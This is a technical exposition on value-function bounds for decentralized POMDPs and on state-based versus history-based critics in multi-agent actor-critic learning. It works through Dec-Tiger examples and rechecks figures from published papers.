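Their second example suits the argument better. A drone searches a grid of nine cells for a car and receives a reward of 100 for reaching it. Moving to a neighbouring cell carries a penalty of 1, and climbing carries a penalty of 2 but lets the drone see every cell. If the drone were going to learn the car's position after its next action anyway, it would have little reason to accept the larger penalty for climbing. Otherwise, a drone that doesn't climb has to search cell by cell on a limited budget.

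### When the error favours waiting

The assumption that the state will soon be visible can also make an agent wait too long. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) gives a small example in which the best an agent can achieve is 0.5, by guessing between two actions. A third action, w, has a Q_MDP value of γ, the discount factor, because Q_MDP is calculated as if the agent will know its state after w and then always guess correctly. Q_MDP therefore ranks w above both guesses, but w is the worse choice because the agent never receives that information.

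The same reversal occurs in Dec-Tiger if opening a door ends the episode, as in some of the learning experiments. The informed controller can then collect the treasure only once, so only joint actions that continue the episode include its 20 points as future value. Listening has a Q_MDP of −2 + 20 = 18 at every step except the last. Opening the right-hand door together has a lower value, 17.89, even if both agents have heard the tiger on the left.

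At the third of four steps, the rule of opening after two matching observations now has a Q_MDP of only 10.49. This is the earlier 9.19 plus another 20 in the 6.5% of games where both agents have mixed observations and listen. The sweep's policy listens until the last step, opens a door after three matching observations, and earns 4.80. But under these rules the team would earn more by opening at the third step. The episode would then usually end without further listening, and the total would be 5.19 − 0.13 = 5.06, where 0.13 is the expected penalty for a fourth listen in the games that continue.

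With the same rewards and the same hearing accuracy, Q_MDP makes the team act one step too early when the tiger resets, which loses 1.61, and one step too late when the episode ends, which loses at least 0.26. Q_MDP undervalues information in the first case, but in the second the team gathers more than it should because Q_MDP assumes that all doubt will end at the next step.

### Problems where it works

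Sutton and Barto's lecture slides, *Partial Observability*, describe the performance of Q_MDP as often surprisingly good, even though it cannot choose an action to gain information. According to *Offline Belief State Planning*, Q_MDP should do well when the optimal policy involves no costly information gathering. Its example of an action that Q_MDP may value poorly is looking over your shoulder before changing lanes, which takes effort and does not move the car.

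Arora and colleagues describe the favourable cases similarly, as those where the agent can learn what it needs to know through actions that are rewarding in themselves. The agents may also receive the same observations whatever they do, in which case no action should be valued more for the information it provides.

A fire-fighting problem that Oliehoek and colleagues introduced comes close to the first kind. Two agents move among a row of burning houses, and the team loses points at every step according to how strongly each house is burning. An agent can see flames only at the house where it is, but it has to go there to fight the fire anyway. With three houses and three steps, the sweep with Q_MDP found the optimal policy. Across all their test problems, keeping at most five continuations was enough for Q_MDP to reach the optimum, except on four-step Dec-Tiger and a four-house version of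 the fire-fighting problem.

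## Values for shared, delayed and private information

If the controller behind Q_MDP receives all the agents' observations but never sees the state, the problem becomes the underlying POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). The optimal value of this problem is Q_POMDP:

Q_POMDP(θ, a) = R(θ, a) + Σₒ P(o | θ, a) maxₐ′ Q_POMDP(θao, a′).

A team could earn the Q_POMDP value if its members broadcast every observation instantly and without any penalty. Oliehoek and colleagues trace the use of Q_POMDP in team planning to two papers from 2005, one of them by Szer and colleagues.

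Q_BG, which Oliehoek and Vlassis introduced in 2007, delays the sharing by one step. When the agents choose their actions, they all know the joint history up to the previous step, and each also knows its own latest observation. This leaves a small Bayesian game (hence "BG") in which an agent's type is a single observation:

Q_BG(θ, a) = R(θ, a) + max_β Σₒ P(o | θ, a) Q_BG(θao, β(o)), with β(o) = ⟨β₁(o₁), …, βₙ(oₙ)⟩.

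The two formulas differ only in where the maximisation is placed. In Q_POMDP it is inside the sum, so the controller can pick a different joint action for every joint observation o. Because Q_BG places it outside the sum, the team must choose rules that determine each agent's action from that agent's own part of o.

Q* is the value when the agents never share information, so the same joint decision rule must apply to every joint history that can occur at a given step.

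### Two steps with and without sharing

In this Dec-Tiger example, two steps remain, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and both agents listen now. Listening earns a reward of −2 in every case, so the values differ only because of what the team can do at the last step.

- Under Q_MDP, the controller sees the tiger and collects the treasure, for a total of −2 + 20 = 18.
- Under Q_POMDP, the controller compares the two observations. They match with probability 0.745, and opening the opposite door together is then worth 17.89. Otherwise the best choice is to listen again. The total is −2 + 0.745 × 17.89 − 0.255 × 2 = 10.8.
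- Under Q_BG, each agent must act on its own observation, because its partner's would arrive one step later. The best of the 81 pairs of decision rules is to listen whatever they heard, for a total of −4.
- Q* is also −4, since a message that arrives after the last action is no better than no message.

Not seeing the state therefore lowers the value by 7.2 points, and not sharing the observations lowers it by another 14.8. Most of the 7.2-point loss comes from games in which the observations disagree and the controller has to pass up the treasure. The rest comes from the few games in which both observations are wrong.

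The agents hear the same sounds in both cases, so the 14.8 points come from being able to compare them. When the agents can do this, they have good reason to open a door in three games out of four. Otherwise, they should never open one.

The same calculation for longer games gives these values for listening at the first step:

| Horizon | Q* | Q_BG | Q_POMDP | Q_MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.00 | −4.00 | 10.82 | 18 |
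| 3 | 5.19 | 8.82 | 13.02 | 38 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 11.02 | 22.70 | 58 |

With a horizon of three steps, not seeing the state accounts for 25.0 of the 32.8 points between Q_MDP and Q*, because a controller that only hears the tiger has to spend steps listening. Sharing observations one step late lowers the value by 4.2, and never sharing them lowers it by another 3.6.

The delayed team's value of 8.82 can be worked out from its last step. By the third step, both agents know what both heard after the first listen. If those two sounds matched, both agents open the door opposite the sound, and each ignores the newest sound it heard, which it has not yet shared. If the sounds differed, they listen again. The last step is worth 12.82, as it was for the team that shared at once in the two-step game, but this team has listened twice instead of once.

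### Why a longer delay cannot help

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the order in the table holds in every Dec-POMDP, for every joint history and joint action:

Q* ≤ Q_BG ≤ Q_POMDP ≤ Q_MDP.

The proof treats Q_POMDP, Q_BG and Q* as one value with different delays. Let Q_k be the optimal value for a team whose members learn each other's observations k steps late. Then Q₀ is Q_POMDP and Q₁ is Q_BG. If h is the length of the game, Q_h is Q*, because no teammate's observation arrives in time to be used. The remaining step is to show that Q_k is never less than Q_{k+1}.

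1. With a delay of k, the agents share a joint history that is k steps old. The planner chooses a rule for the present step that tells each agent how to respond to its own last k observations.
2. With a delay of k + 1, the planner must choose this rule before one more joint observation o becomes common knowledge.
3. For any payoff f, Σₒ P(o) max_β f(o, β) ≥ max_β Σₒ P(o) f(o, β). A team that learns o before it settles on β can always use the same β for every o, so learning o first never lowers the value.
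4. Over the last few steps, the planner has already fixed all the rules, and the two delays give equal values. Going back from there, each earlier step can only add an advantage for the shorter delay.

The last link, from Q_POMDP to Q_MDP, is Hauskrecht's earlier result for single agents.

Q_POMDP corrects one fault of Q_MDP, since its controller gains from observations that reveal the state. But in some problems it can similarly undervalue actions that tell agents what their teammates have observed. This information would help the agents coordinate, but it has no extra value to a controller that already receives every observation.

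### Pruning an exact search

Szer and colleagues' MAA* (multi-agent A*) uses upper bounds of this kind to find an optimal policy without evaluating every policy. It builds joint policies one step at a time. A partial policy fixes the decision rules for the first few steps, and its score is the exact expected reward of those steps plus an upper bound on the reward of the remaining ones. The search repeatedly takes the partial policy with the highest score and extends it with every possible joint decision rule for the next step. It discards any partial policy whose score is no higher than the value of the best complete policy found so far. When no partial policies remain, the best complete policy found is optimal.

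Any upper bound leads to the optimum in the end, so the choice of bound affects only the amount of work. Oliehoek and colleagues ran the search on four-step Dec-Tiger with all three:

| Bound | Policies evaluated | One-step policies extended | Two-step policies extended | Three-step policies extended | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q_MDP | 37,536,938,118 | 7 | 30 | 872 | 5 days |
| Q_POMDP | 559,653,390 | 1 | 7 | 13 | 99 minutes |
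| Q_BG | 301,333,698 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 53 minutes |

The totals and times are reported figures, and the middle columns are derived from the totals. Extending the empty policy produces 9 candidates, a one-step policy 81, a two-step policy 6,561, and a three-step policy 43,046,721. Only one combination of these extensions adds up to each total. Nearly all the work is in the last step, so the amount of work depends mainly on how many three-step policies the bound fails to eliminate.

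At the first step, a loose bound makes the search do unnecessary work. If the team opens an agreed door immediately, Q_MDP gives −15 + 60 = 45. This exceeds the true optimum of 4.80, so the search has to explore that option. Q_MDP rules out only the two joint actions that open different doors, at −100 + 60 = −40. With Q_POMDP, the agreed door comes to −15 + 13.02 = −1.98, and the search can drop every first action except listening. At the last step, Q_MDP adds 20 to every three-step policy, so the search can discard only those that have already lost 15.20 or more.

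Computing the tighter bounds took 0.13 seconds for Q_POMDP and 0.94 seconds for Q_BG, which is negligible compared with the search time. In the three-step game, the search went directly to the optimum with either bound, using 6,651 evaluations compared with 105,228 for Q_MDP. But computing Q_BG took as long as the search itself in that game, so Q_POMDP was the better choice.

The advantage of Q_BG over Q_POMDP depends on the problem. In the four-step fire-fighting problem with three houses, the search made 516,587,229 evaluations with either bound. In a test problem where two nodes share a broadcast channel, the search finished the five-step version in about five seconds with either bound, but with Q_MDP it was still running after five days.

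Q_POMDP and Q_BG are also harder to store than Q_MDP. A planner can keep Q_MDP as a small table over states, but Oliehoek and colleagues point out in their 2013 paper that the space for the other two grows exponentially with the horizon. They therefore designed more compact representations. They also reduced the search by merging equivalent histories and creating the extensions of a partial policy only when needed.

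### A tighter bound with a worse first move

Unlike the exact search, a forward sweep can end with a worse policy when its bound is closer to the truth. In Skewed Dec-Tiger, where the tiger starts on the left with probability 0.8, the first step is a choice between opening the right-hand door together and listening:

| Value of the first step | Horizon 3: open | Horizon 3: listen | Horizon 4: open | Horizon 4: listen |
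|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 2.00 | 5.84 | 11.19 | at most 11.19 |
| Q_BG | 2.00 | 11.29 | 14.82 | 11.96 |
| Q_POMDP | 16.82 | 13.80 | 19.02 | 23.67 |
| Q_MDP | 46 | 38 | 66 | 58 |

With three steps, the team should listen, and only Q_BG ranks listening first. With four steps, the team should open the door, and both Q_BG and Q_MDP rank opening first. Q_POMDP now ranks listening first, although it is much closer to the true values than Q_MDP. These rankings match the experiments of Oliehoek and colleagues, in which the sweep with Q_POMDP did not find the optimal policy at either horizon.

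Q_POMDP's mistake at horizon 4 comes from a plan that only a team with shared observations could carry out. After one listen, such a team would usually be confident enough to open a door at the second step. It would then have two steps left to listen again and open another door, which are worth 10.8 if the agents share observations and −4 if they don't. Q_POMDP includes this second opportunity in its value for listening, which is therefore at least 12.5 points too high, while its value for opening is only 7.8 points too high. Q_MDP is about 50 points too high for both actions and happens to rank them correctly.

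When the sweep kept the two best continuations at each step instead of one, Q_POMDP and Q_BG led to the optimal policy in every problem that Oliehoek and colleagues tested. The exact search on four-step Skewed Dec-Tiger needed fewer evaluations with tighter bounds, as usual: 86 million with Q_BG, 775 million with Q_POMDP and 34 billion with Q_MDP.

### Why Q* depends on the policy so far

A planner can compute all three bounds by working back from the last step. For Q_POMDP, for example, it finds the value of the best joint action after each history and uses those values to compute the values one step earlier. This procedure fails for Q* because the best continuation depends on what the agents would have done after histories that did not occur.

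Suppose that in the three-step game both agents listened, the first heard "left", the second heard "right", and both now listen again. How much is listening again worth if the team acts as well as possible at the last step?

If the team's rule at the second step was to listen regardless of what the agents heard, the answer is still −10.78, because the best rule for the last step is still to open a door after two matching observations.

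Now suppose the team had a different rule at the second step, in which the first agent opens a door if it heard "right", the second opens a door if it heard "left", and each listens otherwise. The joint history is the same, with the first agent having heard "left" and the second "right", so both still listen. But under this rule, any other pair of sounds would have led at least one agent to open a door and reset the tiger. The team therefore doesn't have enough evidence to open a door at the last step, and the best rule is for both agents to listen. The value of the same joint history and joint action is now −2 − 2 = −4.

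Oliehoek and colleagues conclude that, before the last step, the optimal value of a joint history and joint action is undefined unless one also states the policy the team has followed. They therefore define Q* on a joint history θ and a past policy φ, which includes the rule for the present step:

Q*(θ, φ) = R(θ, φ(θ)) + Σₒ P(o | θ, φ(θ)) Q*(θ′, ⟨φ, δ*⟩),

where θ′ is the extended history and δ* is the best next decision rule for a team that has followed φ:

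δ* = argmax over δ of Σ_θ′ P(θ′ | φ) Q*(θ′, ⟨φ, δ⟩).

The sum in the second formula runs over every joint history that φ could have produced, including those that did not happen.

This definition also gives sensible values to mistakes. In the three-step game, if both agents open the same door on the first step, the earlier definition of Q* gives a value of −24.29 because it assumes they then follow the optimal policy as if they had listened. Under the new definition, they take the opened door into account and listen twice, which gives −15 − 4 = −19. Both definitions lead to the same optimal policy, but a planner can compute the new Q* without knowing that policy in advance.

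However, computing Q* in this way is doubly exponential in the horizon, just like evaluating every policy. In the four-step game, a team can reach the last step by 2,187² = 4,782,969 joint past policies. For each of them, the planner must solve a Bayesian game with 43,046,721 pairs of decision rules. The product, about 206 trillion, is the number of complete joint policies.

Oliehoek, Vlassis and Spaan (2007), in *Properties of the QBG-value function*, prove that Q_BG depends on the joint history only through the joint belief, and argue that this is not true of Q*. Their counterexample uses the three-step game and compares the history in which the first agent heard left and the second heard right with the reverse. The joint belief is 0.5 in both cases, but the same next pair of sounds can lead the agents to open different doors in one case and to listen in the other. By symmetry, though,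 the two histories have the same total value, so the example shows only that the actions differ.

In the four-step game, the joint belief does not determine the value of listening again. Suppose that after two listens, one agent has heard "left" twice and the other "right" twice. The joint belief is 0.5, and listening again is worth −10.78 under the optimal policy, because either agent may go on to open a door. If each agent has instead heard one of each, the joint belief is also 0.5, but neither can reach the three matching observations needed to open a door. Both will therefore listen to the end, and the value is −4.

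### Planning over occupancy states

The past policy affects the future only through the probabilities it gives to states and joint histories. A planner can therefore forget the policy and keep those probabilities. Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin (2015), in *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models*, describe this approach, which they trace to work by Dibangoye and others in 2013. Oliehoek also published on such summaries that year. The distribution ζ(s, θ) over states and joint histories is the occupancy state. When the team uses the joint decision rule δ, it changes as follows:

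ζ′(s′, θao) = Σₛ ζ(s, θ) P(s′ | s, a) P(o | a, s′), with a = δ(θ).

The expected reward of the step is R(ζ, δ) = Σ ζ(s, θ) R(s, δ(θ)), summed over all states and joint histories. Writing T(ζ, δ) for the new occupancy state, the optimal value satisfies

V(ζ) = max_δ [ R(ζ, δ) + V(T(ζ, δ)) ].

This is an ordinary Bellman equation, with occupancy states in place of states and decision rules in place of actions. The planner works before play begins and receives no observations, so the next occupancy state is never random. The agents never need to know the occupancy state.

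In Dec-Tiger, the occupancy state after the first listen consists of eight probabilities. The four for the tiger on the left are 0.361 for both agents hearing "left", 0.064 for each of the two ways to disagree, and 0.011 for both hearing "right". The four for the tiger on the right mirror these. With two steps to go, the value of this occupancy state is 7.19, the average over histories given earlier. The two past policies in the example above produce different occupancy states after the second step, so the planner keeps the −10.78 and the −4 separate.

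The optimal value is also piecewise linear and convex. Each fixed plan for the remaining steps has a vector of expected returns, with one entry for each combination of state and joint history. The plan's value at an occupancy state ζ is the sum of these entries weighted by ζ, and the optimal value is the highest such sum over all plans. A plan computed for one occupancy state therefore gives a lower bound on the optimal value at all the others.

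Dibangoye and colleagues describe a solver that uses this by keeping lower and upper bounds on V. It repeatedly runs forward from the start, choosing the rules that look best under the upper bound, and tightens both bounds as it goes. When the bounds meet at the starting distribution, the policy is optimal.

The problem is still hard in the new formulation. An occupancy state has an entry for every state and joint history, so its size can grow exponentially with time, and the maximum still ranges over all joint decision rules. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026), which applies the idea to games between opponents, likewise concludes that the value equation is correct but the size of the decision space remains a problem.

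### How far current planners get

*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* reduces the work of choosing a joint decision rule by planning for one agent at a time, though the agents still act simultaneously during play. For each stored vector, the planner can find an agent's best action separately for each of that agent's histories. At the last step of four-step Dec-Tiger, an agent has three actions and eight observation sequences, so this takes 24 comparisons per vector instead of a search through 6,561 decision rules. The work per choice becomes polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of vectors, but the planner makes twice as many choices in a two-agent problem.

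The paper reports Dec-Tiger results for up to 100 steps. Each figure for the two versions of its own solver is the best of three runs, with a limit of one hour on a single processor core. It also lists results for FB-HSVI, a 2016 solver by Dibangoye and colleagues that works on occupancy states. The last column below gives the value of a policy that anyone can assemble by hand from short ones:

| Horizon | One agent at a time | Both agents at once | FB-HSVI | Chain of short policies |
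|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.18 | 15.18 | 15.18 | 15.18 |
| 20 | 30.37 | 30.37 | 28.75 | 32.98 |
| 40 | 67.09 | 67.09 | 67.09 | 67.09 |
| 100 | 170.91 | 169.30 | 170.90 | 170.91 |

The chains work because a team can finish a short policy, disregard everything it has heard, and start again. By symmetry, the tiger is then equally likely to be behind either door, so each short policy earns its usual value. For 100 steps, the chain has 32 copies of the optimal three-step policy and one of the optimal four-step policy, for a total value of 32 × 5.1908 + 4.8028 = 170.91. The best reported results at 10 and 40 steps also equal the values of chains of these two policies. Dec-Tiger therefore demands much less long-range coordination at 100 steps than one might expect from the length of the horizon.

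At 20 steps, the solvers missed a better policy. The team can play the three-step policy five times, then use the last five steps to listen four times and open a door if at least three of the four sounds agree. These last five steps are worth 7.03, for a total of 32.98. The 30.37 in the table matches the combined value of four three-step policies and two four-step ones. The solver is guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy only in the limit of unlimited running time, and an hour was evidently too short.

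Methods in which each agent learns separately did far worse in the same tests. At 100 steps, the better of two such methods scored −165.42, while a team that only listens scores −200.

Other recent planners give up exactness but compute a limit on how far their policies can be from the optimum. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, search for policies that depend only on each agent's most recent observations, and they cap the number of partial policies explored. A separate search computes an upper bound on the optimum. Previously, Q_MDP was the only bound computable for such long horizons, and for 100 steps of Dec-Tiger it would be 1,978. Koops and colleagues replace it with a bound for a team that learns the state only at regular intervals, so the planner has to reason about uncertainty for only a few steps at a time. On a box-pushing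 problem with up to 100 steps, their policies came within 1% of the upper bound.

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) tests a new method on Dec-Tiger and three other problems, and still treats FB-HSVI as the state of the art for near-optimal policies that use full histories. Karabulut and Braun (2026) reduce the number of joint policies by counting how many agents follow each individual policy, without recording which agents they are. Dec-Tiger allows this because its two agents have the same actions and observations, but with only two agents the method can at most halve the number of joint policies.

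## State values under the team's own policy

Q_MDP, Q_POMDP and Q_BG all describe teams that know more than the real agents do. The critic in actor-critic training instead estimates the return the team gets under its current policy, however poor that policy is.

Each actor is a randomised policy πᵢ(aᵢ | θᵢ) with adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. Training changes the parameters in the direction

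gᵢ = E[ Q^π(θ, a) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | θᵢ) ],

where the average is over the joint histories and joint actions that the team meets while following π. The factor ∇ log πᵢ is the change in the parameters that makes action aᵢ more likely after history θᵢ. The history value in front of it sets the size of the change, so an action becomes more likely if its value is higher than that of the alternatives after the same history. Under the usual assumptions, Amato explains, this procedure converges to a local optimum.

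A state-based critic replaces Q^π(θ, a) in this formula with Q^π(s, a).

### COMA and MADDPG

Two methods made this replacement common. COMA (Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients) tries to isolate each agent's contribution to the shared reward. It subtracts the average value of the actions the agent might have taken, with its teammates' actions a₋ᵢ held fixed:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | θᵢ) Q(s, ⟨a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ⟩), summed over the agent's actions a′ᵢ.

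Suppose that at the last step of Dec-Tiger the tiger is on the left and both agents open the right door, for a reward of 20. If one agent's policy was to listen half the time and open the right door otherwise, then with the other agent's action fixed, the average reward over its two actions is (20 + 9)/2 = 14.5. That agent's own contribution is 20 − 14.5 = 5.5.

MADDPG (Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) handles continuous actions and agents with competing interests, so it trains a separate critic for each agent. Its actors use only the latest observation, while its critics use all the agents' observations and optionally the state. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2022) classify it as a state-based method in *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, because the combined observations reveal the state in its test problems. They also list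 six later methods with state-based critics and a large hide-and-seek experiment in which agents learned to use tools. In their view, researchers had come to treat the critic's input as an engineering choice with no theoretical importance.

COMA's convergence argument treats the team as a single agent. Lyu and colleagues object in their later journal article that this works only if the agents can observe the state. In Dec-Tiger, an agent may listen or open a door when the tiger is behind the same door, depending on what it has heard, so no policy that depends only on the state can describe its behaviour.

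### An average over histories

At a given step, the on-policy state value is

Q^π(s, a) = Σ_θ P(θ | s) Q^π(θ, s, a),

where Q^π(θ, s, a) is the expected return when the joint history is θ and the true state is s.

Unlike Q_MDP, the state value under the team's own policy doesn't involve a controller who can see the tiger. For the first listen of the three-step game, it is 5.19 under the optimal policy, while Q_MDP is 38. The two values agree at the last step, where both equal the immediate reward. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) works through the last step for two agents who have heard the tiger on different sides. In that case, averaging the values of the two states gives the correct history values.

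An on-policy state value is too high after some histories and too low after others, whereas Q_MDP is never too low. These on-policy errors cancel when averaged over all the histories at a given step, so a state critic can predict the team's average return perfectly and still be wrong after each history.

### A value that needs a clock

The definition above refers to a given step, but most critics receive only the state. The obvious equation for such a critic is

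Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Σₐ′ P(a′ | s′) Q^π(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount factor. Lyu and colleagues point out that P(a′ | s′), the probability that the team takes joint action a′ in state s′, is undefined without a time index. In three-step Dec-Tiger with the tiger on the left, a team with the optimal policy listens together with probability 1 at the first two steps and 0.065 at the third. No single number describes how likely it is to listen in that state.

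Adding a time index solves the problem, but such values generalise poorly from one step to another and are uncommon in practice. Lyu and colleagues therefore consider three ways of combining the steps:

- The probability in the distant future may never settle down.
- The average over the first N steps may not settle either. Their counterexample is an agent that takes action 0 once, action 1 once, then repeats this pattern in blocks whose length keeps doubling. The share of 1s swings between one half and one third forever.
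- A discounted average, in which step t has weight γᵗ, always exists for γ below 1.

They use the discounted average, ρ(a | s), which makes the equation solvable, but the resulting value now depends on the discount factor and on how often the team visits the state at each step. The 2022 paper avoids the difficulty by using a finite horizon, which leaves only finitely many steps to average over.

### Rows and columns

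The gradient from a state critic is correct if, for every joint history and joint action,

Q^π(θ, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q^π(s, a).

That is, the state values, weighted by the joint belief, must average to the history value. Lyu and colleagues explain why this generally fails with a table that has one row per history and one column per state. For Dec-Tiger, the table below gives the value of listening at the second of three steps under the optimal policy:

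| What the agents heard | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right | History value | Belief-weighted state value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "left" | 14.70 | −30.33 | 13.34 | 7.19 |
| Different sides | −10.78 | −10.78 | −10.78 | 7.19 |
| Both "right" | −30.33 | 14.70 | 13.34 | 7.19 |
| State value | 7.19 | 7.19 | | |

A history value averages one row, weighted by the joint belief, while a state value averages one column, weighted by how often each history occurs in that state. With the tiger on the left, the weights are 0.7225, 0.255 and 0.0225, and the state value is 7.19. No weighting of the two column averages can recover a row. The critic is 6.15 too low when the agents agree and 17.97 too high when they disagree.

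Whichever door the tiger is behind, listening has a state value of 5.19 at the first step, 7.19 at the second and −2 at the last. A critic that isn't given the time step averages these to (5.19 + 7.19 − 2)/3 = 3.46. It then gives listening a value of 3.46 after every history, whether the agents have heard nothing, heard the same thing or heard different things.

Lyu and colleagues prove that a state value can be a biased estimate of the history value. Their proof uses two joint histories that give the same joint belief but lead the agents to act differently later. The two history values then generally differ, but the belief-weighted state value is the same for both histories, so it cannot match both values. In four-step Dec-Tiger, the two histories after which listening again is worth −10.78 and −4 are such a pair. Both give a joint belief of 0.5 and occur at the same step, so adding the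 time step to the state would not distinguish them.

### From a biased value to a biased gradient

Errors in the values of joint histories can cancel before they reach the actor, because each agent's update averages over what its partner may have heard. They cancel in the table above because the history values average to 7.19 both for an agent that heard "left" and for one that heard "right". With a clock, the state critic would therefore give each agent the right average value for its second listen. The 2022 paper calls the condition on joint histories necessary for an unbiased gradient, but it is only sufficient.

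Lyu and colleagues acknowledge in the journal article that biased values could average to an unbiased gradient, and prove separately that the gradient can be biased. The gradient's bias depends on whether the state value, averaged over everything agent i does not know, equals that agent's individual-history value.

In four-step Dec-Tiger, when both agents follow the optimal policy, the value of listening at the third step depends on what an agent has heard. It is 10.99 if the agent has heard the tiger on the same side twice, and 2.42 if it has heard the tiger once on each side and so will not open a door. The state critic gives 8.80 in both cases, even when it also receives the time step as input.

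These errors alone would not change either agent's choice, because opening a door by itself is worth less. The way many implementations use the critic causes a more serious error.

### Listening earns no credit

Actor-critic programs often learn a value V for a state or history, without an action, and estimate how good an action was from the next reward and the change in V. For a state critic, this one-step advantage is

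A = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

When both agents listen, r is −2 and the tiger does not move, so s′ = s and

A = −2 + γV(s) − V(s) = −2 − (1 − γ)V(s).

With no discounting, the advantage of listening is −2 after every history except at the last step, whatever the agents hear. Listening changes what the agents know, but V(s) does not depend on what they know. A history critic would use V(θ′) − V(θ) instead, and V(θ′) rises when both agents hear the tiger on the same side.

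Discounting can add another distortion. If the team expects a positive return, the second term makes listening look slightly worse as the team improves. If the team expects a loss, postponing that loss counts as a gain. For example, with γ = 0.9 and V(s) = −20, the advantage of listening is zero.

In the original game, where the tiger resets, V under the optimal policy is the same for both positions of the tiger, so V(s′) is the same whatever the agents do. All actions are therefore ranked by their expected immediate reward alone, as they are by Q_MDP.

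The third step of the four-step game shows how much this matters. Suppose both agents follow the optimal policy but occasionally try another action, as actors do in training, and one of them has heard "left" twice. Its partner almost always listens at this step.

| The agent's action | Expected immediate reward | Actual expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Listen | −2 | 10.99 |
| Open the right door | 5.68 | −12.71 |

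The one-step advantage is higher for opening by 5.68 + 2 = 7.68, but opening is actually worth 23.70 less. The partner, unaware of the reset, opens a door at the last step with probability 0.3725. Even if the first agent listens then, the last step is worth −18.39. The gradient therefore pushes an actor away from the optimal policy, although the critic's state values are exact. A clock does not change the ranking of actions, because it adds the same amount to every action at a given step.

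If opening a door ends the episode, the advantage for opening has no V(s′) term, so the comparison between opening and listening depends on V. Under the same four-step policy, a critic that isn't given the time step has V = 7.80. The advantage is 5.68 − 7.80 = −2.12 for opening the right door and −2 for listening. Listening still has the higher advantage, but by only 0.12, when the real difference is 5.31.

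Amato predicts that agents with a state critic would learn to open one of the doors and hope for the best, since listening does not raise the value of the state. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same prediction. The premise is right, but the conclusion needs a further condition. In the version that ends when a door opens, jointly opening an agreed door without using observations has an expected advantage of −15 − V. Without discounting, this exceeds listening's advantage of −2 only if V is below −13.

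Weak teams can meet that condition. Lyu and colleagues describe one that listens twice and then opens whichever door seems more promising, with each agent guessing if it has heard one of each. Each agent picks the right door with probability 0.7225 + 0.255/2 = 0.85, so the last step is worth

0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100 = −12.175.

The team's expected return is −16.175 before the first listen and −14.175 before the second, and its average V over the three steps is −14.175. At the second step, listening is worth 0.825 more than opening an agreed door, which is worth −15. The state critic gives −2 for listening and −0.825 for the agreed door, so it wrongly ranks the door higher. The agents would still have to switch to opening the door together, because an agent that opens a door alone without using its observations gets −46 on average.

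### Checking the published figures

Lyu and colleagues illustrate their 2022 theorem with three-step Dec-Tiger. The agents follow a policy they describe as optimal, listening twice and then picking the most promising door. Lyu and colleagues report that listening again is worth 13.8859 after both agents hear the tiger on the right, but the state value of listening again is −16.175 whichever door the tiger is behind.

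Those figures do not belong to the optimal policy, which listens again after mixed sounds. Its values at that step are 13.34 for the history and 7.19 for either state. The starting value of the team that guesses after mixed sounds is −16.175. The journal article confirms this by assigning that value to the empty history.

The other number, 13.8859, is harder to explain. If the joint belief that the tiger is on the right is 0.9698, opening the left door together has an expected reward of 17.8859, and subtracting 4 for two listens gives 13.8859. But agents who guess after mixed sounds would often open different doors, and for them listening again is worth only −1.00.

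One policy reproduces both figures. If each agent breaks a tie in favour of the first sound it heard, it is still right 85% of the time, and the game's value at the start is still −16.175. After both hear "right", they always open the left door together. The total is then 13.8859 if it includes the first listen, which a history value should leave out. Lyu and colleagues do not state this rule, so it is only a possible explanation.

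The journal article specifies random guessing and gives more of the working. The following table compares the figures from both papers with a fresh calculation:

| Quantity | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: listen again after both hear "right" | 13.8859 | 13.34 (optimal policy) or −1.00 (random guessing) |
| 2022: listen, either state | −16.175 | 5.19 or 7.19 (optimal policy, first or second step) |
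| Journal: listen at the start | −16.175 | −16.175 |
| Journal: listen, either state | −18.175 | −18.175 from its equation, −8.77 as an average over histories |
| Journal: listen again after both hear "left" twice | 19.93 | 17.93 |
| Journal: state critic's average for opening right after hearing "left" twice | 4.465 | −0.854 |

The state value of −18.175 follows from the equation with ρ(a | s). The team listens at two of its three steps, so with no discounting, every next action in the equation is a listen with probability 2/3. This makes the expected number of listens three instead of two, and the value is −6 − 12.175 = −18.175. The article also describes the state value as an average of history-state values, but averaging those values (−16.175, −14.175 and 4.05) gives a different number. The value of 4.05 is for a third listen, which the team never takes.

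The figure of 19.93 leaves out the 2 points for listening. The correction hardly affects the argument, since 17.93 is still far from −18.175.

The last row matters more because the article uses it as an example of a biased gradient. Opening a door ends the episode in this version, so the state value of opening is simply the reward. The history critic and the state critic must therefore agree, and both give −0.854. The reward for opening a given door also differs between the two states, while the value of listening is the same in both, so the article is wrong to conclude that the state critic updates all actions equally. The general proof does not depend on this example, and the first listen would have been a valid one, since its history value is −16.175 and its state value is −18.175.

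The published numbers therefore overstate the error for a team that plays well. The 2022 figures differ by 30 points, while the gap for the same history under the optimal policy is 6.15, or 9.88 if the critic isn't given the time step. But the history value and the state value differ under all of these policies, and the theorem requires only that they differ.

### Noise from the hidden state

Even an unbiased state value can make learning noisier. The agent chooses its action without knowing the state, so a state value gives the same action after the same history different scores in different states, whereas a history value always gives it the same score.

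Lyu and colleagues give the example of a barista who must serve coffee or tea without knowing which the customer prefers. The right drink earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1, and both preferences are equally likely. The history value of serving tea is 0. Its state value is 1 if the customer prefers tea and −1 if the customer prefers coffee, so it has the same average but a variance of 1.

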